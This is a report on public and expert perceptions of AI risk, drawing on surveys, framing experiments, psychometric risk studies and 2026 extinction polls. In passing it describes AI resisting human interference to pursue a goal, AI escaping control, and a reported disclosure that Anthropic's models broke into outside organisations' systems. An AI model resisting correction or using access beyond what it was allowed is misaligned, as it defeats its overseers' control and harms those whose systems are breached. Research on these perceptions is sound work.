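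Autonomy again raised perceived harm in two larger experiments, though the effect was tiny in the largest, which had 1,451 participants. It did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. A few sentences about one imaginary assistant can therefore slightly change how people see AI as a whole. A picture someone has held for years may have more influence. Still, the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues give no reason to think that people like Ana and Ben would agree on policy if they pictured the same system.

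### Assumptions and definitions

These pictures rest on more general assumptions about technology. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, looked for these assumptions in interviews with the public. It describes four in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and notes that one person can hold several, even when they conflict.

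- AI is innovation. Technology exists to make life easier, so people presume that it is good and find its harms hard to see.
- AI is the opposite of humanity. It will replace people at work and make them lazier, duller and worse at relationships, and it operates without human involvement.
- AI is a consumer product, so the main social problem is that some people can't afford it.
- AI is objective. If it does damage, a bad actor must have misused it.

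The assumption about bad actors makes misuse much easier to imagine than biased data or misalignment. These two different dangers are hard to understand under that assumption because each can cause harm without anyone intending it. FrameWorks is concerned with biased data, as when police software sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because officers made more arrests there in the past.

The institute also tested ways of changing these assumptions. Its methods supplement (May 2026) reports 8,255 participants, including 7,867 in three survey experiments. The rest gave interviews, joined focus groups or answered a pilot survey. In the pilot, 250 people defined AI in their own words. Some described it as an imitation of human intelligence, others as a human creation that needs programming, a form of computation, or a sentient, autonomous being.

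Each of the 250 then read one of five short definitions, all of which described AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people less inclined to focus on AI as conscious. But the pilot had no comparison group that read no definition, so part of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice.

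The survey experiments did have a comparison group. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was about 4% to 6% lower after messages about the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. An explanation that AI "echoes" society's biases had little effect by itself, but raised awareness of harm from biased AI by 6.5% when it also mentioned who holds power. These effects are small. The last experiment tested 14 messages on about 225 people each, with several outcomes per message, so a few differences would look significant by chance. The institute ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, from before ChatGPT's release to a few months after it.

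The interviews and focus groups are more directly relevant to catastrophic risk. Some participants began by saying that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over", an idea familiar from films. After reading a definition that describes AI as having no consciousness, they seemed reassured and turned to what people could do with the technology. FrameWorks considers this a success and recommends the definition to campaigners, partly because it calms such fears. It regards the existential threat as a misconception that distracts from bias and injustice.

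However, the definition reassures people by describing AI as unconscious, and the argument for catastrophic risk does not depend on AI being conscious. Ben could accept that AI is an unconscious process for finding patterns in data and still give his unsupervised system an 8. The participants' reassurance is therefore weak evidence that their original worry was mistaken, although it suggests that some of them worried because they imagined a conscious machine.

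Some of the beliefs that the institute scored as misconceptions are also less clearly wrong than others. There is no good evidence that AI can now "feel emotions just like humans." But "AI can develop a consciousness" is a claim about what is possible, and Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which most experts thought AI sentience possible, though experts agree that no current system has it. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition is only a starting point and leaves out technical detail. The definition doesn't mention that some AI systems act on what they find, which is the detail that matters most for questions about catastrophe.

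## What people mean by AI risk

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked some of these people to give their main reason in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports that the most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%). Next came harm to accurate information (18%), worries about people's ability to control AI (17%) and the use of AI for crime or other bad purposes (11%). Only 9% mentioned job loss.

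Many of the answers in the largest group are about how AI will change us as people. A woman in her thirties wrote that overcoming hardship is "essential to forming our character". A teacher feared that children would leave the difficult part of learning to AI and never develop curiosity or problem-solving skills.

This harm can happen even when the technology works. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for an essay and gets a good one. A researcher would find no misalignment, because the chatbot did what the pupil wanted; no loss of control, because anyone could have switched it off; and no misuse, because nobody meant any harm. The teacher would still say that the pupil had lost something.

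### How Pew sorted the answers

Researchers turn thousands of written answers into percentages by "coding" them. They draw up a list of labels, read each answer and attach the labels that fit. Someone who writes that people will stop thinking and will believe every fake video would get two labels. Pew's figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can get several labels. The researchers then combine related labels into the broad groups that appear in headlines.

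Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the figures for each label. Of the five labels in the group about abilities and connections, the most common by far is that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think (22%). It would rank first even without grouping, since the next most common label, difficulty telling what is real, has 11%. The ranking of concerns about control depends more on the grouping, because Pew combined "AI taking over" (9%) with "no control over AI" (8%), and each of these is about as common as job loss.

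People grouped under the same label can also mean different things. As an example of concern about control, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about slow lawmaking, which is a different concern from a machine that resists being switched off. The phrase "taking over" is also ambiguous. The teacher used it to mean that AI was taking over human traits such as creativity. The 9% may include both people who pictured machines ruling humans and people who were thinking of AI taking over in offices and classrooms.

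Pew has no label for extinction, so it must have put any answer that AI would kill everyone under another label, perhaps "AI taking over" or "other" (6%). Pew kept separate labels for concerns as rare as 1%, so such answers were probably very uncommon, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

The percentages also cover only people who rated the risks as high, because Pew put the question only to the 1,515 people in one half of its sample who had done so. About 15% of all adults rated the risks as high and gave lost abilities or connections as a reason, and about 5% rated them as high and gave AI taking over as a reason. Pew did not ask the 26% of adults who rated the risks as medium to explain their rating.

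Earlier in the questionnaire, Pew had also asked respondents how important it is to be able to tell AI-made pictures and text from human-made ones, how much control people have over AI in their own lives, and how concerned they were that people will get worse at doing things on their own. These subjects closely match the three most common reasons, so the answers were not entirely unprompted. None of the published earlier questions mentioned jobs. The question order may therefore have pushed the loss of abilities up the ranking and jobs down, although other surveys suggest that the concern about abilities is real.

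### Jobs and control in a second survey

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach a different conclusion: "The public fears AI getting out of control". The researchers recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose them to resemble the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each participant wrote down their fears and hopes about AI, which the researchers compared with the views of the 100 people on *Time*'s 2023 list of influential figures in AI.

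The participants' own words don't support the headline. They mentioned lost jobs 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times and misinformation 55 times. "AI becoming uncontrollable" came fourth, with 49 mentions. The table lists these counts beside Pew's. Its first row adds up three fears that Moreira and colleagues counted separately: less inventive thinking, overreliance and weaker social ties.

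| Concern | Pew Research Center: share of answers | Moreira and colleagues: mentions per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lost abilities or connections | 27% | 22 |
| False or unreliable information | 18% | 17 |
| Control of AI | 17% | 15 |
| Bad or irresponsible use | 11% | 20 |
| Lost jobs | 9% | 44 |

The two surveys' results differ most on jobs. They are nearly the same on control and fairly close on abilities and information. They also differ on bad use, partly because Moreira and colleagues count surveillance, environmental damage and the copying of creative work as bad use.

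The two surveys' results may differ for several reasons. Pew asked only people who thought the risks were high "for society" why they thought so, while Moreira and colleagues asked everyone what they feared. People who earn money from small online tasks may also feel unusually exposed to automation. Pew's earlier questions had also drawn respondents' attention to other subjects.

The headline about control fits a later part of the study better. In that part, participants imagined a future ten years away and picked, from each pair of aims, the one they wished had been funded. The aims came from the *Time* figures' hopes and fears, and included using AI for scientific breakthroughs. Of the 40 aims, "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" ranked third and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" sixth.

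By then, however, participants had read the views of at least five of the *Time* figures, and they were choosing from a list someone else had written. They ranked "Avoid using AI to develop novel pathogens" 34th, even though an engineered disease is one of the main ways researchers think AI could contribute to mass death. Broad aims may have attracted more votes than specific ones.

Moreira and colleagues contrast the public with the influential figures, who they say emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Their evidence can't establish a motive because it consists of magazine interviews in which journalists asked each person about their own work. Lost jobs were the most common theme in those interviews, as they were among the public.

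### Newer answers

Jobs also came first in an early 2026 survey of 1,741 American voters by the polling firm Change Research, which asked how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that roughly one in five of those who answered raised lost jobs or wealth going to the owners of the technology. The next most common themes were the erosion of truth and the decline of human skills. A question about the next five years probably invites predictions about the economy more than Pew's question did.

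Dozens of the voters, disproportionately younger women, wrote about the water and electricity that data centres use. One said she did not want to "have to fight for water in five years". Only 2% of the answers Pew collected in 2025 concerned the environment. The questions are too different to prove that concern rose, but data centres had become much more prominent in the meantime.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers that 1,087 US adults recorded in March and April. Asked broadly how they felt about AI, they most often worried about a lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth. A few said that even the people who build AI don't seem to be in control of it. Neither firm lists extinction among its main themes, though both published summaries rather than full counts.

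People who use AI a lot also complain that it gets things wrong. In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* lists unreliability as the most common concern (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%). In Pew's survey of the general public, only 3% of those who explained a high rating mentioned AI's mistakes. People who have to check a chatbot's citations every day have more reason to think of its mistakes.

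"Autonomy and agency" was third on Anthropic's list (21.9%). Claude did the coding. The category covers AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and people having to use AI against their will. An alignment researcher would regard AI acting without oversight as a separate problem from the other two. Having to use AI was a common complaint among the voters Change Research surveyed. Some resented AI features in search engines that they had not asked for and could not turn off.

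The concern about skills also appears outside the United States. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a national survey, respondents with university degrees were more concerned about relying too much on AI and declining personal skills than about losing jobs. Concern about harmful use was low at every level of education.

### What ready-made lists leave out

Giving people a list of concerns makes their answers easier to compare, but they can only rate what is on it. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 issues. Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, job loss fourth, and superintelligence thirteenth.

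The list did not include lost skills or dependence on AI, the most common answer in Pew's survey. The researchers compiled the list from concerns they found online and heard from others. When Anthropic (2026) gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 harms that included "cognitive dependency", 56% were at least somewhat worried about it. It ranked second, behind job loss (64%) and ahead of misinformation (52%).

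Superintelligence came thirteenth in the Clearer Thinking study, below scams, even though participants were given a specific description of the danger. They read that an AI with a goal such as making as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from interfering, and that a superintelligence going wrong "could mean the end of all life on earth". The ratings were close together, so the order of the lower items is uncertain. Every issue except the suffering of AI systems averaged above "somewhat concerned", so thirteenth place does not mean that people dismissed the danger.

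Anthropic's respondents likewise worried more about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", but at least a quarter were somewhat worried about each of the 20 harms. Few people mention a rogue AI scenario unprompted, though many express some worry when a survey lists it.

How researchers ask about concerns can also change how many they find. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) required participants to describe their concerns about AI systems with social skills or write that they had none, and 36.5% reported none. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) instead presented concrete situations in which people might use AI. Its participants named a wider range of risks than the researchers had expected from earlier studies, but they knew less about harm from how companies develop these systems.

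Taken together, the answers give a fairly stable inventory of what the public means by AI risk.

- **Character and skill:** people become dependent, lazy, less creative or less able to think.
- **Relationships:** people lose touch with one another. Few mention this unasked (2% of Pew's answers), but when Pew asked directly, 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 5% expected it to make them better.
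- **Livelihood:** people lose work or pay, and the gains go to the owners of AI.
- **Truth:** fake videos and false claims spread, and AI itself makes mistakes.
- **Crime and surveillance:** fraudsters clone voices, and governments or companies watch people.
- **Control:** machines take over, laws come too late, or people can't avoid using AI.
- **Environment:** data centres use up water and electricity.

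Lists of catastrophic risks, with entries such as bioterrorism and autonomous warfare, leave out most of the public's concerns. Broader lists, such as the one in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, cover many more of them, so at least some people who work on AI safety consider these concerns too.

Even where experts recognise the harm to skills, they tend to give it less weight. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name their main worry, and only 2.3% of the answers concerned lost skills. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. Weapons and cyberattacks were near the top of both rankings.

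### Harm to oneself, to society and to humanity

Americans tend to see AI as riskier for others than for themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. When rating how risky AI will be on a five-point scale, 24.1% chose one of the two highest ratings for themselves, 34.7% for the average American and 48.6% for society.

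"Me" and "the average American" are both individuals, so the gap of about 11 points between them suggests that some people think they are more careful, more skilled or better protected than others. The further 14 points between the average American and society may reflect collective harms. For example, a voter who never believes a fake video still has to live under a government that other voters chose after believing one.

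In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Anthropic's figures on dependency show a similar pattern. About a fifth of the people worried about dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would seriously disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Many of the people who fear dependency are evidently thinking of somebody else, such as their children or pupils, or of a future in which they rely on AI more.

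Many people have already encountered harm from AI. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a British survey of 3,513 people published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two-thirds said they had encountered such harm at least a few times. False information was the most common (61%), followed by financial fraud and deepfakes (58% each). These are also among the dangers people name most readily.

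Harm to humanity also differs from harm to society, because a society can recover from losing trust in the news but not from extinction. Pew, Eom and colleagues and Clearer Thinking all asked for overall ratings of the effect on "society", a word that can cover anything from minor harms to human extinction. The 57% who told Pew that the risks to society are high were not thereby saying that AI threatens human survival, and most of those who explained their answer wrote about something else. To find out what people think about extinction, pollsters have to ask about it explicitly, which creates other difficulties.

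## How lay people and experts weigh risk

Two people can agree on every fact about a danger and still disagree about how risky it is, because "risk" has more than one meaning. In technical use, it usually means expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. The public's risk ratings also depend on other features of the danger, such as whether people chose to face it and whether they can do anything about it. The common summary that experts judge risk by deaths and lay people judge it by dread is partly right about the hazards psychologists first studied, but it describes judgments about AI poorly.

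### Expected harm

Suppose falls from ladders kill 100 people a year in a country where a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000. The plant's expected death toll is also 100 a year (100,000 ÷ 1,000). Someone who cares only about expected harm would pay the same to remove either danger. Many people would want to deal with the plant first, because its neighbours never agreed to the danger and can't protect themselves by being careful.

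Multiplying a risk's probability by the number of people it would kill can put extinction from AI at the top of a list of risks, even when its probability is low. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that all of them die comes to 80 million expected deaths. Fake videos and lost jobs do serious harm, but hardly anyone expects them to kill that many people.

The answer depends heavily on the probability. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall from 80 million to 8,000, a factor of 10,000. The way researchers ask the question can shift people's estimates by far more than that.

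The comparison also depends on the period that the 1% chance of extinction covers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) quotes a World Health Organization figure of about 1.19 million road deaths a year. The 80 million expected deaths from extinction far exceed the roughly 12 million road deaths over the next ten years, but are fewer than the roughly 119 million over the next hundred. Someone who still ranks extinction first over a century must be counting more than the deaths of people now alive, for example the loss of all later generations.

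### The psychometric model

In the psychometric model, people rate hazards on scales, and researchers look for the qualities that make a hazard seem risky. People tend to rate a hazard as riskier when they dread it, are unfamiliar with it, have not consented to it or cannot control it. The founding study, *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), asked only 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies.

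*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how experts and three lay groups rated the risk of 30 hazards. The lay groups were League of Women Voters members, students and Active Club members. Participants gave the least risky hazard a score of 10 and scaled the others from there, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Estimates of annual deaths were available for 25 of the hazards. The experts' scores matched these estimates so closely that the paper concluded experts treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The lay groups' scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

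Motorcycles and swimming each killed about 3,000 people a year, according to *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a teaching document with figures from research in 1976. All three lay groups rated motorcycles highly risky, and all three thought swimming less risky than the experts did, partly because they had the numbers wrong. League members guessed 1,600 deaths a year for motorcycles and 930 for swimming, and students guessed 1,600 and 370. But a lay person with the right numbers could still reasonably call motorcycles riskier, because far more people swim than ride, so each rider faces a greater danger than each swimmer.

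The groups disagreed more about nuclear power. League members and students rated it the riskiest of all 30 hazards, while the experts rated it much lower. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in any year. Multiplying those figures gives an expected toll of less than 0.002 deaths a year from such an accident.

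All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, and the experts largely agreed with everyone else. They too saw nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. However, the experts' risk scores had no relation to any of the nine qualities. For League members and students, the researchers could predict risk scores almost perfectly from dread, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Lay people therefore took deaths into account when they judged risk, but they also considered qualities that the experts recognised and left out.

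AI has some of the qualities that raise perceived risk. Drawing on earlier research, Rafe and colleagues describe it as new and hard for people to feel in control of, though they did not measure these qualities themselves. Their analysis suggests that ratings also depend on the person. They sorted 5,255 US adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their views on AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29.1% of the sample. Groups that worried more about AI also rated driving hazards such as speeding as more serious in their own communities. A high rating for AI may therefore partly reflect how much someone worries in general, or how readily they choose the top answer in a questionnaire.

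### AI experts and the German public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) used the psychometric approach to compare 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71. Each scenario completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI ...", with endings ranging from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity".

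For each scenario, people rated how likely it was, how much risk it posed to them personally and how useful it would be. They also rated its "value", meaning how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating over all scenarios | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
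| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more of the scenarios to happen than lay people did, saw less risk and more benefit in them, and viewed them less negatively. All four differences were statistically significant, though Brauner and colleagues call them generally small. The two groups ranked the scenarios similarly, particularly for value (correlation 0.855).

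The public and the experts disagreed most about likelihood. The experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI will improve people's health (experts 69.3, public 19.7) and that it will favour certain groups of people (experts 66.7, public 13.0). The public thought it more likely that AI will escape human control (public 18.1, experts −24.2). Both groups thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, but the experts thought it much less likely than the public did (experts −76.0, public −19.8).

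The researchers then calculated how much perceived risk and benefit each counted towards people's overall view of AI. Experts who saw 10 points more risk tended to rate AI's value about 2 points lower, and those who saw 10 points more benefit rated it about 6 points higher. Among the public, the differences were 3.6 and 7 points. Benefit counted 3.19 times as much as risk for the experts and 1.95 times as much for the public.

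These figures come from comparing people. Brauner and colleagues also compared the scenarios to see whether the riskier ones got lower value ratings. In that analysis, risk had almost the same weight for the experts (−0.483) as for the public (−0.504), and benefit had somewhat more weight for the experts (0.795 against 0.710). The paper's headline finding that experts give risk less weight than the public does holds when comparing people, but hardly at all when comparing scenarios. In both comparisons, experts rely more on benefit, relative to risk, than the public does.

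The "experts" are also a mixed group. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and by emailing people who had published or spoken on AI, and 77 of the 119 lived in Germany. Just over half described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, rather than as experts. The expert sample was mostly male, with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample had slightly more women than men and a median age of 51. Some of the gap between the two groups could come from age or sex.

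Ratings of single scenarios need particular care, because only about 25 experts rated each one. Some are also hard to take literally. Both groups rated "is misused by criminals" more negatively than "destroys humanity" (−66.1 and −43.4 for the public, −92.1 and −80.8 for the experts). Most people finished the survey in about ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that it captured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. Their discussion also describes the public as more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but in the published ratings the experts were more negative.

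### Germany and China

For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the same team put the same 71 scenarios to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. The last two rows of the table show how heavily risk and benefit each weighed in a scenario's value.

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Personal risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
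| Value | −11.9 | 19.7 |
| Weight of risk | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.715 | 0.484 |

The German participants gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk, while the Chinese participants weighed the two almost equally. Even so, the Chinese participants were much more positive about AI. They saw less risk and more benefit, and they tended to view a scenario with neither as mildly good, while the Germans tended to view it as mildly bad. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may be part of the explanation, but they did not measure it.

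Neither sample represents its country. The researchers recruited through friends, colleagues and relatives, the median ages were 25 and 28, and most participants had degrees. Only about a dozen people from each country rated any one scenario, so a striking result can come from very few answers. For example, every German who rated the scenario in which AI "knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible value.

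The researchers did not select the German sample for knowledge of AI, yet its average risk rating (18.4) was close to that of the AI experts (19.3) and far from that of the German public (34.7). Its likelihood rating was also closer to the experts' than to the public's. With 52 people this could be chance, and some of them may have known a lot about AI. But it suggests that being young and educated may account for part of what looks like an effect of expertise.

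### Deaths and dread

The experts in *Rating the Risks* could count deaths because deaths from motorcycles and surgery happen every year. Nobody has such figures for an AI catastrophe, so anyone who gives a probability has to rely on judgement. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) warns that experts who must rely on judgement may be as overconfident as lay people. In one test it describes, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges did.

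Even the calculation behind the fear of extinction can include more than expected deaths. A 1% chance that everyone dies and a disease certain to kill 1% of the world's population both come to 80 million expected deaths, but people who worry about existential risk generally consider extinction far worse because nobody would be left to recover. They may include this in the calculation as a larger harm by counting everyone who would otherwise have been born. In the psychometric tradition, catastrophic potential and threats to future generations are among the qualities that affect how people see a hazard.

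Extinction from AI would be fatal, involuntary, unfamiliar and beyond most people's control, so it should score very high on dread as well as on expected harm. If a researcher ranks it first, readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether it came from calculation or dread.

Hardly any lay people mention extinction when asked open questions about AI, yet it should be the first thing they mention if dread determined what they worry about. In the argument over nuclear power, by contrast, the public feared a catastrophe that most technical experts thought remote.

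A likely explanation is availability, the psychologists' term for people's tendency to judge an event more likely or more common if they can easily remember or imagine it. Slovic and colleagues report that Americans thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Newspapers gave accidents far more coverage. They also quote research which found that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Many people have now seen a fake video or heard of someone losing work to AI, so these harms probably come to mind more easily than extinction, which no one has experienced.

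Availability can also make a danger seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who lists all the improbable ways buried nuclear waste could leak, and an audience that leaves thinking about how much could go wrong. A survey that describes AI destroying humanity may have a similar effect, and so may an alignment researcher's daily work. Slovic and colleagues thought availability could mislead both the public and experts, by exaggerating the public's fears and by keeping experts from seeing ways a system could fail.

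Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the AI experts' risk ratings don't look much like that product either. Across the 71 scenarios, neither the experts nor the public gave significantly higher risk ratings to the scenarios they thought more likely. This is weak evidence, because many of the scenarios were positive, and a good outcome does not become riskier when it is more likely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the same German public, also found no significant relation between likelihood and value. That is less surprising given that the question told people to assume the scenario came true.

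Perceived benefit seems to influence experts' sense of risk as well as their overall view. AI experts who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.295), and the link was stronger among the public (−0.639). A technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, so someone who judged risk only by deaths would have no reason to think it safer because it was useful. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people adjust their views of risk and benefit to fit each other because mixed feelings are uncomfortable. The correlations can't confirm this, since people may instead see less benefit in AI because they already think it dangerous.

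This could help explain why AI researchers in general are more optimistic than the public. But Brauner and colleagues did not report results for safety researchers separately, so we can't tell from their averages whether people who fear extinction weigh risk and benefit the way other AI experts do.

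## What polls on human extinction from AI measure

In 2026 polls, between 27% and 73% of Americans gave worried answers about human extinction from AI. Events explain part of the spread, since the highest figures followed a wave of public warnings in September. Differences between the questions explain much of the rest. People who are concerned that AI might threaten human survival don't necessarily expect it to, and even those who do may not want politicians to put it ahead of the cost of living.

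### A question repeated since 2023

The longest polling record comes from the company YouGov. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of those surveyed, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

The two questions before it may have alarmed people. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the other, about pausing AI development, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, after feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and asked about a pause only after the question on extinction. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. The result was again 46%.

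When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, 43% were concerned. The share fell to 39% in YouGov's March 2024 survey and to 36% at the end of that year, according to MarketingProfs, a website for marketers. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and to 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

Most of these later surveys covered about 1,100 people and have a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between 43% and 45% could be chance. The ten-point fall and the nine-point recovery are too large for that. By April 2026, concern had only returned to its 2023 level. The first survey came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause, so 46% may have been a temporary high. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, a YouGov article from September 2026,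 reports that concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives.

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults on behalf of Yahoo how likely they thought several outcomes were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". That is more than the share who were concerned about the end of the human race in June 2025 or April 2026, even though people who expect the end of the human race would normally be concerned about it.

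One possible reason is that "humanity" can mean either the human species or the qualities that make people human. When pollsters ask open questions, many Americans say AI will make people lazier and less able to think. Some of them may regard that as the destruction of humanity.

### The warnings and polls of September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in the second week of September. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that he accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam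 Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed it. President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction.

Public First polled 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, within days of these events. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Several news reports rounded the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds". Another 22% said the risk was very small or nonexistent.

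Politico also asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Asked what should happen next, 48% said that AI is already "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits.

*Will AI harm humans* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is a much weaker claim than Politico's, because a model could harm people without coming close to wiping out humanity.

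The highest figure for concern came at the end of the month, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of all respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac then asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI, 33% chose autonomous agents, 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Harm from autonomous agents, which alignment researchers fear most, was thus the minority choice. The 52% may include people who fear an engineered pandemic as well as people who fear everyday crime.

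Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm, but the poll question doesn't establish that, because it measured how many people were more worried about each danger, not how strongly they felt. People who were very worried about both still had to choose one.

Americans agreed much more about what companies and the government should do. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, while 9% opposed it. It also found that 91% considered guardrails for AI very or somewhat important. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of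 AI companies.

This support is weak evidence of concern about extinction in particular. Since 86% backed the standards and only 73% were concerned about survival, at least 13% of Americans wanted the standards without having that concern. Someone whose main worry is fraud or chatbots that harm children also has reason to want them. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that runs surveys with the Associated Press. People could give that answer because of these other worries too.

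The September warnings may have contributed to the high figures, but nobody can tell how much, because neither Politico nor Quinnipiac reported earlier answers to its question about survival. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, YouGov's account of a survey from 18 to 21 September, is consistent with such an effect. Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September.

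### Concerned, likely and a priority

In two other surveys, people had to weigh AI against other concerns. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three as the most likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey from 29 May to 3 June 2026 in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely and which two issues mattered most to them.

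| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% concerned |
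| Jain, June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
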